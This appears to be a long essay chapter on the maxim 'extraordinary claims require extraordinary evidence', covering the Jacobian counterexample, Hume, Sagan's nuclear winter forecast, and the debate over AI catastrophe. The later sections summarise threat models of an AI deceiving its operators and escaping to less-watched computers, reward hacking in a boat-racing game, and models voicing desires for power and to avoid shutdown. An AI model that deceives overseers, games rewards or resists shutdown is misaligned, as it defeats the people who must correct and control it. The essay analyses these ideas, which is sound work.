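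### The Jacobian counterexample

Some evidence is so strong that the starting odds hardly matter. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying. A rule is reversible if its output always determines the input. According to the conjecture, any such rule that is reversible in a small region around every input is reversible overall.

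On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. His social media post, which gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title, was very casual. Mathematicians had seen many mistaken solutions to this problem, so the post alone was weak evidence. But it came with a formula. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), gives a rule that turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

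- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the rule is not reversible overall. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The rule is reversible around every input if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, and here it is always −2. Checking this takes longer but is still routine algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification and is dated the same day as the announcement.

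The formula still looks like a miracle. Tao points out that well over a thousand terms in the determinant could have spoiled the result, and all of them cancel. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. But the evidence that it works is neither plentiful nor strange. If the formula were wrong, people and programs checking it separately would almost certainly have found the error. Someone who had been nearly sure of the conjecture and someone who had always doubted it should therefore now agree that it is false in three dimensions. (The two-dimensional case is still open.)

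They did not have to trust Alpöge or the AI model, or wait for an explanation. Tao did provide one: three inputs have the same output because a product of three different factors can be split into one factor and the other two in three ways.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source. That was a reasonable response to a bare assertion about a famous open problem, but the three lines of algebra and the three inputs would have settled the matter better than any news report.

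## Can a rule for reported events be applied to forecasts of catastrophe?

Anyone who doubted the Jacobian counterexample could check it by putting the three inputs into the formula, but nobody can confirm a forecast of catastrophe without living through the catastrophe. Hume asked whether the person reporting a miracle was lying or mistaken. A forecast has no eyewitness, so someone who hears one has to ask whether the argument behind it contains an error. The forecaster's honesty matters less, because an honest and able scientist can still leave something out.

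### Errors in arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such errors. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

They suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term of the sum, the risk from a flawed argument, is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

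The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 90 per cent. A reader gives the argument one chance in five of being sound, and would otherwise put the probability at one in 1,000. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8, or about 18 per cent. This is far below 90 per cent, but about 180 times the reader's estimate without the argument.

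The prior improbability of the catastrophe still counts. The reader falls back on it if the argument fails, and it is also a reason to suspect that the argument is flawed. If a calculation shows that a bridge cannot support its own weight, but the bridge has stood for a century, the engineer should recheck the calculation. A reader who chose "one chance in five" by judging only the quality of the argument has overlooked the prior improbability and should choose a lower figure.

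How much weight the prior should get depends on where it came from. People expect lead to fall because they have seen it fall many times. But a low prior may only mean that nobody has thought about the question, in which case an argument that identifies an overlooked cause is a good reason to change it.

Counts of true and false reports are harder to apply to forecasts of catastrophe. A witness or a medical test can have a record of errors in similar cases, but arguments about catastrophes are few, concern different subjects and vary in quality. Ord and colleagues therefore look at error rates in other kinds of work. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug in about 1 or 2 per cent of cases. These figures suggest that one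 chance in 1,000 of a flaw is optimistic, but they come from routine work and are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong about something that has never happened.

An argument has one advantage over testimony. Other people can check whether its theory is adequate, whether the model applies that theory properly, and whether the calculations are right, but nobody can look again at what a witness saw. A second argument also helps if it is independent of the first, though two calculations that share a false assumption will both be wrong, like two witnesses fooled by the same conjuring trick.

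### What Hume's remarks cover

Hume writes that his reasoning about miracles applies to prophecies "without any variation", since all prophecies are "real miracles". He is talking about supernatural foreknowledge, because he says a prophecy can prove that somebody speaks for God only if foretelling the future "exceed[s] the capacity of human nature". He thought that people forecast from experience all the time, as they do with the weather. A scientist who calculates the effects of a war is doing the same kind of thing, even if the calculation is poor. Hume's remark therefore doesn't imply that forecasts of disaster need the same evidence as a resurrection.

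Hume's note on the Indian prince is more relevant. He says that to put nature in an unfamiliar situation is to make "a new experiment, the consequence of which is always uncertain". People may guess the outcome by analogy, but this "is but conjecture". The remark counts against anyone who is sure that something cannot happen because it never has, and equally against anyone who is sure that it will. In Part 2 of the essay, Hume says that people ordinarily assume that things they have not experienced resemble things they have, a rule that favours the doubters. His own example of ice shows that this rule can fail when an effect appears suddenly at a threshold, because people cannot foresee the effect from milder cases.

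Hume also says that many analogies make "the decay, corruption, and dissolution of nature" probable. Testimony can therefore establish an event that seems to tend towards "that catastrophe", such as the eight days of darkness, provided the testimony is "very extensive and uniform". So he did not regard the end of the world as a miracle. But he is discussing reports of past events, and even for those he requires extensive testimony. He also doesn't say when nature will dissolve, and an event that is almost certain to happen eventually can still be very improbable in any one century.

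None of these remarks concerns technology, and Hume never discusses a scientific argument for a coming disaster. The remarks support the conclusion that a catastrophe is not a miracle merely because it is unprecedented, but they do not establish how probable such a catastrophe is.

### Sagan's standard for apocalyptic predictions

Three years after *Cosmos* made the saying famous, Sagan published his own forecast of catastrophe in *Foreign Affairs*. Sagan (1983) begins the article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, by setting a standard for the forecast. To be taken seriously, he writes, apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters" where less is at stake.

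This sounds like the saying, but Sagan asks for better evidence because the stakes are high, and he did not think the catastrophe improbable. In his next sentence, he says it is natural to assume that ten thousand thermonuclear explosions at about the same time might have catastrophic consequences. He does not explain why high stakes call for better evidence. Perhaps he thought a false alarm about the end of the world would do more harm than other mistakes.

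Later in the article, Sagan seems to take the opposite view, writing that "it is wise to contemplate the worst" when a matter is so grave and uncertain, especially if the probability of the worst is not extremely small. Sagan does not draw the distinction himself, but the two remarks are compatible if the first is about what scientists owe the public before they announce a disaster and the second is about what governments should do once scientists have made a serious case.

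He did recognize that the best kind of evidence was unavailable. He wrote that the long-term effects of nuclear war cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once".

### The 1983 study

The idea began in 1982, when the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were studying how nuclear war would affect the ozone layer and thought of the fires it would start. Their rough calculations showed that the smoke could block much of the sunlight. Sagan and four colleagues then worked out how this would affect temperatures. Dark smoke absorbs sunlight high in the air but lets much of the ground's heat escape, so the ground cools.

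In *Nuclear winter* (1983), Turco, Toon and colleagues simulated several dozen nuclear wars. In many of those involving several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT), smoke and dust circled the Earth within one or two weeks. Daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that 100 megatons exploded over major cities would be enough to keep land below freezing for months. The two superpowers had about 15,000 megatons between them.

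An obvious objection from experience to the forecast of nuclear winter was that the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons in tests without any noticeable cooling. Sagan answered that the tests were spread over many years, took place on deserts, coral atolls and tundra, and set no fires. In Hume's terms, the circumstances were different, and a nuclear war that struck cities would be a new experiment.

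The forecast therefore depended on how much smoke burning cities would produce. In the main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, Sagan gives these assumptions:

| | Area burned | Material burned per square centimetre | Share that becomes smoke | Resulting smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cities | 12,000 km² | 10 g | 1.1% | 13 million tonnes |
| Suburbs | 230,000 km² | 1.5 g | 3.6% | 124 million tonnes |

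The last column follows by multiplication. The total is about 137 million tonnes, and Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at roughly 100 million. Nine-tenths of this smoke comes from the suburbs, so the result is sensitive to how well suburbs burn. If only half as much of the burned material there became smoke, the total from both areas would be about 75 million tonnes. (Forest fires would add more.)

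### What the critics attacked

Martin (1988), in a paper also called *Nuclear winter*, argued that the choices behind the 1983 forecast leaned towards the worst case. He thought that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. Sagan's notes on the scenarios support the suspicion, because in the 100-megaton war 3.3 per cent of what burned in the inner cities became smoke, three times the share in the main scenario.

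The model was also one-dimensional, so it followed smoke up and down but not across the globe. It did not properly account for the oceans, which hold heat and would warm nearby land. Sagan acknowledged both limits. He estimated that winds might reduce a temperature drop of 40°C to one of 30°C, but ignored this correction in the rest of the article to give "a small margin of safety". He also ignored some effects that might prolong the cold. A margin of safety makes sense when choosing a policy, but in a forecast it makes it harder for readers to tell what the forecaster thinks most likely.

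Martin also reports that, according to another scientist, Michael MacCracken, the study's draft got the density of the smoke wrong by a factor of two. When the scientists corrected the error, they also cut the war in their main scenario from 10,000 megatons to 5,000, and the two changes together left the predicted effects the same. This shows how much freedom a modeller has when no observation determines the answer, though it does not show that anyone chose the scenario to save the result.

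The boldest claim came from a companion paper by a group of biologists and Sagan, which concluded that human extinction was possible. Martin objected that they never explained how everyone would die in a place like Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep. His example makes extinction look less likely, but the biologists had said only that they could not rule it out.

Other critics turned Sagan's principles against him. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz 1986), which declared the theory dead, opens with Sagan's sentence about higher standards of evidence. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), Seitz wrote that "the extraordinary evidence for his extraordinary" claims had not been forthcoming. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) placed the theory in a line of failed alarms that included the "population bomb" and a supposed cancer epidemic from industrial chemicals.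 This counts false alarms as one might count a witness's false reports. Such a record is a reason to examine the next alarm closely, but a mistake about population growth doesn't help anyone estimate how much smoke a burning city gives off.

Martin noticed that the two sides were trying to prove different things. Sagan's side thought it was enough to show that the worst might happen. The critics wanted to know the most likely outcome, and expected Sagan's side to show with high certainty that nuclear winter would follow a war. The critics had no models of their own and mostly pointed out uncertainties in the existing ones. This can show that a forecast is unproved, but someone who says the climate would be safe is also making a forecast.

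### Later models

More detailed studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme cold. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work on the subject, came to prefer the name "nuclear autumn", though they denied that this overturned the basic idea. The US National Research Council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and judged that the effects were about as likely to be worse than in its main scenario as to be milder. The uncertainty was therefore no reason to expect a mild result.

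Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller war between India and Pakistan. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), most of the new studies predicted global effects, but one from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found hardly any effect on the climate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that researchers largely agree the Earth would cool substantially if a large amount of soot reached the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

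Counting the studies on each side would not settle this. Scouras and colleagues found that some studies assume an amount of smoke based on earlier work instead of calculating it. If that figure is wrong, ten such studies can agree about the cooling and all be mistaken.

Ross also points out that university scientists have tended to predict severe effects and weapons scientists mild ones, and that weapons laboratories benefit from policies that severe effects would call into question. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a physicist at one of those laboratories, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Hume advised the wise to be sceptical of any report that "favours the passion of the reporter", and both camps give some reason for such scepticism. But a motive is a weaker reason to doubt an argument than to doubt a witness, because a witness's word may be the only evidence, whereas other scientists can test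 an estimate of how high smoke rises by measuring real fires.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) recommends such measurements, along with organised comparisons between models. Its committee found that uncertainty grows at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies, and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. It also found that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

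Seitz is therefore right about the most dramatic claims of 1983. Nobody has produced strong evidence that 100 megatons would cause a nuclear winter in any realistic war, or that the cold would kill everyone. The more modest claim, that a large nuclear war could seriously cool the planet, is still a serious possibility after four decades of criticism.

### What Sagan wanted governments to do

Sagan thought that governments should act without waiting for certainty. He admitted that the calculations could not be "assured prognostications", but estimated that the threshold for catastrophe lay somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands. He proposed cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90 per cent, and said that a prudent policy would assume a threshold below 500 warheads.

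He rejected other remedies. Shelters would do nothing for countries outside the war. A missile defence that let through only 5 to 30 per cent of warheads might still let through enough to cause the catastrophe. With arsenals below the threshold, by contrast, no accident or act of madness could cause it, and he thought the remaining weapons would still deter an attack.

The case for cutting nuclear arsenals rested only partly on the climate model. Sagan noted that people already wanted large reductions for various reasons, and a smaller war would kill fewer people whatever effect the smoke had. The exact target was easier to dispute, because it depended on the threshold, and later researchers doubted that there was a sharp one.

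The US Department of Defense drew a different conclusion in a 1985 report to Congress, which Scouras and colleagues quote. It agreed that the possible effects on the climate made preventing nuclear war even more important, but saw no reason to relax deterrence because of them. Sagan had argued that these effects would make a large first strike suicidal even if the victim never fired back, so leaders who understood this would be less likely to order one. The department replied that nobody could know what Soviet leaders believed about the climate, or how that belief would affect them in a crisis. Better climate models could not have answered those questions.

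## How do skeptics of AI catastrophe use the saying?

Skeptics of AI catastrophe use Sagan's saying against forecasts that advanced AI will kill everyone, much as Seitz used it against Sagan's own forecast of nuclear winter. The argument seems to be more common than the saying itself. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the three objections they considered most popular in the media, and the saying is not one of them. The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms, which could be true whether or not extinction is likely.

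### Marc Andreessen in June 2023

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. On 6 June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen Horowitz), a long essay that called for faster AI development and, as Fortune (2023) reported, dismissed fears about it as an "irrational" moral panic. He asks of the forecast of catastrophe, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complains that the only reply is that he can't prove it won't happen, and he calls the position "a conspiracy theory about math and code". He also writes that AI is not a killer robot that will spring to life "like you see in the movies".

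Those passages demand evidence without using the saying. It appears in a later account of an interview Andreessen gave that month, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#386* (2023), published on 22 June. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments of the podcast's guests and break them into premises. One premise they list for Andreessen is "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof", which they mark as explicit, meaning that he stated it. They mark the next premise, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, as implicit, meaning that the models inferred it.

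The words may still not be Andreessen's, because the premises are summaries. One of the two people who checked the method on thirty speakers also noticed that an earlier version had altered some premises. The reconstruction is fairly good evidence that Andreessen relied on the idea in June 2023, but weak evidence for the wording, which has Truzzi's "proof" instead of Sagan's "evidence".

In both the essay and the reconstruction, Andreessen mainly objects that nobody can test the claim. The reconstruction has him conclude that it is religious speculation and not science. But an untestable claim need not be improbable. Nobody can check whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, but it would not be extraordinary if he did. None of the historical formulations counts a claim as extraordinary because it is untestable. Sagan's comes closest, because he wanted evidence that had survived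 skeptical examination, and an untestable claim cannot supply any. But the saying adds nothing in that case, since there is no point in asking for extraordinary evidence when no evidence could support the claim.

The claim is also easier to test than Andreessen suggests. Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that the critical moment comes when an AI system can deceive its operators or get past security measures. It would then escape to computers that people watch less closely and improve itself there. People can look for deception and escapes long before any catastrophe. Only the catastrophe itself resembles Sagan's nuclear war, which nobody could test more than once.

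Andreessen's second objection, as reconstructed, is that the forecasts contradict themselves. They describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course. This would be a good objection if cleverness guaranteed sensible goals, but proponents of the forecasts deny that it does. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the proponents' view with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat. A more capable system might pursue a badly specified goal more effectively without correcting the goal.

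### David Shapiro's essay

The clearest use of the saying is in the title of David Shapiro's essay *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, subtitled "Why the AI Safety Doomers are Still Lost". Shapiro, who makes YouTube videos about AI, was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others about how AI could take over. He wrote the essay about two years after a March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. He writes that "AI will probably kill everyone" is "an extraordinary claim with a dearth of evidence".

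He doesn't define "extraordinary", but his examples suggest that he means strange and unprecedented. He says the forecasters describe how a technology that nobody has invented yet will go wrong, and "in the writing world, we call this science fiction". None of them foresaw that programs that predict the next word would bring AI this far, so he sees no reason to trust them about what comes next.

Flournoy's principle that stranger claims need stronger evidence would justify Shapiro's demand. Flournoy also wanted people to confess their own leanings before judging strange facts, and Shapiro does. Shapiro once believed much of what he now attacks, and he admits that warning people about AI made him more famous and that he enjoyed it. Hume's essay supports Shapiro's demand less well. A machine cleverer than people would be a new situation, like the Indian prince's first winter, and Hume asked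 for strong testimony in such cases without treating them as miracles.

Resemblance to science fiction is poor evidence either way, because novelists imagined submarines and Moon landings as well as time machines. But it is a reason to suspect that people repeat stories of AI catastrophe because they enjoy them, as Hume thought they did with miracles. Shapiro similarly suggests that people notice bad news more than good and that "selling doom" brings money and status. This might explain why some people make the forecast, but it doesn't identify a mistake in their reasoning. Investors in AI also have a motive to play down the danger, since they do better if nobody is frightened of it.

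Shapiro offers his own evidence that AI is safe, writing that the pause never happened and "nothing bad happened either". That counts against anyone who predicted a disaster within those two years. But people who expect disaster from much stronger systems would also have predicted two years without one, so the likelihood ratio for their claim is close to 1.

He also invites readers to ask the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT whether they care about human life, and reports that they do. Their answer is testimony, so we can ask, as Hume would, how surprising it would be if it were false. Companies train these systems to give acceptable answers. A system would probably give this one whether or not its behaviour elsewhere matched, so the answer is very weak evidence that it cares about human life.

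Shapiro's best evidence comes from his own experiments, in which he found it easy to give AI whatever values he wanted. Even here, he has to guess that what worked on the models he tried will work on far more capable ones, and he rejects guesses of that kind when the people he calls doomers make them.

### The same argument without the saying

Researchers who doubt the danger tend to simply say that it is improbable. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". In the interview, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she explains that she believes a superintelligent system would care about human values such as not killing people. Calling the idea unlikely is a claim about its prior probability, so Laplace's rule would justify demanding strong proof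 if her reason is good.

A listener commenting on the website of The Studies Show, a podcast, makes the skeptical case more fully than most published versions do. The listener compares forecasts of AI catastrophe to Thomas Malthus's 1798 prediction that population would outgrow the food supply, and to later alarms about overpopulation, peak oil and the Y2K computer bug. The listener concludes that the burden of proof falls "firmly" on those who want others to worry, and recommends reserving judgement until they produce evidence.

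The appeal to failed predictions of disaster resembles the second part of Hume's essay, where he distrusts reports of religious miracles because earlier ones have so often been false. The record is harder to interpret for disasters than for miracles, because a list of disasters that failed to happen includes both false alarms and dangers that people averted. Programmers spent years correcting the Y2K bug before the date arrived, so its harmless outcome doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

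An opinion piece in Fortune (2024) applied a related standard to policy. It argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. The discussion so far, according to the piece, rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Whether the standard for making rules should also be the standard for belief is a separate question.

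### Is the claim extraordinary?

Put together, the skeptics' argument runs as follows.

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
3. The evidence for it is not extraordinary.
4. Therefore nobody should believe it.

The conclusion follows only if "extraordinary" keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. If it means strange, or like science fiction, many people will agree that AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim. But the saying is then false, because ordinary experiments can establish something as strange as arithmetic in honeybees. If it means improbable, the saying nearly follows from the arithmetic of probability, but skeptics need to give a reason for thinking that AI catastrophe is improbable.

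Some skeptics point out that the base rate of human extinction is zero. Nobody could observe any other rate, because after an extinction there would be no people left to observe it. Earlier centuries also had no machines more capable than people. Humanity's survival so far is good evidence against dangers that have been present all along, such as asteroids, but much weaker evidence about a new one.

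Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gives better reasons, which Koçak and colleagues reconstruct from another episode of the podcast. He expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way, as they did with jet engines. He also expects many organisations to build advanced AI, so well-behaved systems could help stop a rogue one. If he is right, catastrophe is improbable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, argues that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

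More news about present-day AI may not settle that dispute. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about extinction and found that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts.

Estimates from people who have considered the arguments suggest how extraordinary the claim is. Another comment on The Studies Show cites a forecasting tournament in which the median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3.9 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of prediction, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups' estimates barely moved closer after they discussed their reasons with each other.

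In odds, these figures are about 1 to 25 and 1 to 260, so new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25 would bring the typical expert to even odds, and a ratio of 260 would do the same for the typical superforecaster. Rouder and Morey's skeptic about precognition needed a ratio of a million. Neither group of forecasters thought extinction likely, but even the more skeptical group did not treat it as anything like a miracle. Both groups would also reject the claim Shapiro attacks, that AI will *probably* kill everyone. His argument could succeed against that claim without disproving a 4 per cent estimate.

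### What the evidence looked like in 2023

The third premise can be checked against the evidence. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined a four-step argument that AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of them develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of those seek power, and people permanently lose control as a result. Hadshar reviewed published work on the second and third steps and interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on the danger and none of whom was a skeptic.

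The evidence was strongest for what researchers call specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward rather than what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

Some AI systems had already done harm. A health-care system in use in 2019 predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients' care because of unequal access, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. This harm was nowhere near a catastrophe, but the listener who wrote that widely used AI had caused "zero real world harms" had overlooked cases like it.

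The evidence for the other steps was thinner. Hadshar found few examples of systems whose goals matched the designers' intentions during training but differed from them afterwards, and, as of 2023, no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. The support for power-seeking was mainly conceptual arguments and some formal proofs, based on the idea that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", too weak to justify great confidence either that the danger was large or that there was none.

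One interviewee said the best objection they had heard came from "really smart people", who said that if they accepted arguments of this sort, they would also have to believe many others "saying crazy sounding things". The researcher agreed that the evidence was weaker in kind and easier to fake. Hume made a similar complaint about testimony that could support the miracles of every religion equally well.

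But the interviewees also relied on conceptual arguments. One guessed that these carried 60 per cent of the weight and examples 40 per cent, and another said that details of what current systems could do mattered little. A skeptic who reports a "dearth of evidence" has therefore answered only part of the case. To answer the arguments, the skeptic must find a flaw in them or show that one is likely.

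### Should weaker systems already be causing harm?

Shapiro dismisses such findings as "artificially constructed experiments". The phrase fairly describes the boat race, but not the health-care system, which assessed real patients.

The findings also bear on Andreessen's complaint that nobody can test the claim. The argument Hadshar examined predicts that some systems will do what their instructions reward rather than what their designers meant. Researchers can test this prediction, since they could have looked for such systems and found none.

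The listener at The Studies Show argued that the harm from AI should grow as systems become more capable, just as gradual warming brings gradual harm. By this reasoning, if superintelligent AI is going to be terrible, slightly weaker AI ought to be "pretty bad too".

By 2023 there were tentative signs of such a trend. Hadshar reports early experiments in which larger language models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. But a model's stated desire for power is weak evidence of what it would do, as is a chatbot's assurance that it cares about human life. Hadshar also leaves open whether specification gaming caused these answers.

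The listener also assumes that trouble would grow gradually. Hadshar cites another experiment, in which researchers gave AI agents slightly wrong goals. The more capable agents departed further from what the researchers wanted, and the departure was sometimes very sudden. Mild behaviour in weaker systems may therefore be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave, just as Hume's Indian prince could not have inferred from mild cold that water freezes.

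### Intermediate steps and extinction

Skeptics can also reply that cheating at a game is a long way from killing everyone, so these findings support at most an intermediate step. The table gives invented estimates from two skeptics for Hadshar's four steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying each skeptic's estimates shows how strong this reply is.

| | First skeptic | Second skeptic |
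|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous | 80% | 80% |
| Some systems develop goals that conflict with human goals | 40% | 1% |
| Some of those systems seek power | 20% | 20% |
| People permanently lose control | 10% | 10% |
| **All four steps** | **0.64%** | **0.016%** |
| **All four, if the second step became certain** | **1.6%** | **1.6%** |

Proving the second step would multiply the first skeptic's estimate by only 2.5, because this skeptic did not rely much on that step failing. The second skeptic's estimate would rise a hundredfold. In general, proving a step that has probability *p* can multiply the total by no more than 1/*p*, if the estimates for the other steps stay the same. Both skeptics would still think catastrophe improbable, but anyone who had called it practically impossible on the grounds that AI systems do as they are told would have to reconsider.

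The findings Hadshar reviewed fall well short of proving the step. Driving a boat in circles to collect points does not show that a program has goals that threaten anyone's life. Hadshar points out that a badly specified goal would cause large-scale harm only if the fault were subtle enough for people to use the system in high-stakes settings, and the system's behaviour then differed extremely from what they intended.

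Reports of misbehaviour by present-day systems all depend on the same extrapolation to much more powerful ones. Accumulating such reports would therefore not strengthen the case as the varied evidence for drifting continents did. If the extrapolation is wrong, they all fail together, like the testimony of the witnesses who had all watched the same conjuring trick. Evidence about the later steps would be more useful, such as a test of whether people can detect and shut down a capable system that is working against them.

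So the third premise is defensible, at least for the evidence of 2023, if it means that none of it makes extinction from AI more likely than not for someone who starts with a low estimate. But it is false if it means there is no evidence at all, because an observation that raises the probability from 0.64 to 1 per cent is evidence, even though the claim is still improbable.

### From not believing to denying

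The argument's conclusion is that people should not believe the claim, but they can easily go from there to saying that it is false. The listener at The Studies Show avoids this, admitting that the arguments don't "definitively establish" that the danger is unreal. Shapiro goes further, writing that AI is "highly corrigible" (easy to correct and control) and "not at all latently evil", and that there is no evidence that keeping it on humanity's side is "even remotely difficult".

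The first two of these statements are claims about AI, so by Truzzi's rule they need evidence too. Proponents stress this point and argue that the promise of safety also requires extraordinary evidence. A typical superforecaster could agree with Shapiro that AI will probably not kill everyone and still find his confidence unsupported. Such a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at only 0.38 per cent, but could also think that nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people.

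## How do proponents turn the saying back?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, forecasts human extinction if anyone uses "anything remotely like current techniques" to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*). Reason's review of the book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, invoked the saying and said the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of extraordinary evidence.

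Some proponents reply that the promise of safety is the extraordinary claim. The writer Holden Karnofsky argues that every view of humanity's long-term future is extraordinary, so calling one of them extraordinary is not an argument against it. Other proponents admit that their conclusion is startling but say it follows from ordinary premises.

### The demand for proof of control

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* reverses the saying outright. It concludes that "AI risk is the ordinary claim", that the idea of safe AI is "the extremist viewpoint", and that nobody has extraordinary evidence for that idea. Better-known proponents make similar arguments in different words.

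Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that anyone who says people can control a superintelligence has the burden of proving it. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that such control is possible.

His standard of evidence is also very high. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he wants complete safety because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when extinction is possible. He argues that nobody could prove a system safe even if it were. No evidence could then satisfy him, and parapsychologists made the same complaint about their critics.

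Yampolskiy also asserts that no safe design exists. This claim covers every possible design, and by Truzzi's rule it needs its own evidence. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning against such claims: "It is an enormously strong statement to say that you *cannot* do a thing". A single safe design would refute Yampolskiy's claim, much as three inputs refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments is that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent. This rules out predicting every decision, but controlling a superintelligence may require predicting much less. A weak chess player, for example, can predict that a champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. Yampolskiy accepts that people might predict a superintelligence better than chance.

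He also argues that the first AI with general human-level ability will be, in effect, a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build, and that only a tiny minority of those designs are safe. Laplace could treat numbered tickets as equally probable because nobody chose among them, but engineers choose and test their designs. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists this reply among many objections to his own side.

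Some of the optimists he quotes give reasons to expect control. Baumann points out that designers can set an artificial agent's goals, which no company can do with its employees, and that only one of many possible methods has to work. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, adds that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't come close to showing that someone will find a method in time.

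### Failure as the default

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" A proof about a computer's circuit diagram might show that no program can change a certain memory cell. But attackers have changed such cells by rapidly switching the cells on either side, because real transistors do not behave exactly like the ideal ones in the proof. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they approve of justified risks and that their argument does not depend on a small danger that nobody can rule out. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to a car with faulty seatbelts.

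Proponents hold that disaster happens "by default". Like "extraordinary", the phrase sets the starting odds. If disaster is the default, people who expect success have to explain what would prevent it. But someone must first show that disaster is the default. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives part of the case, which is that developers grow today's AI systems rather than engineer them like machines. Nobody directly chooses the resulting drives, so they may match the developers' intentions only loosely.

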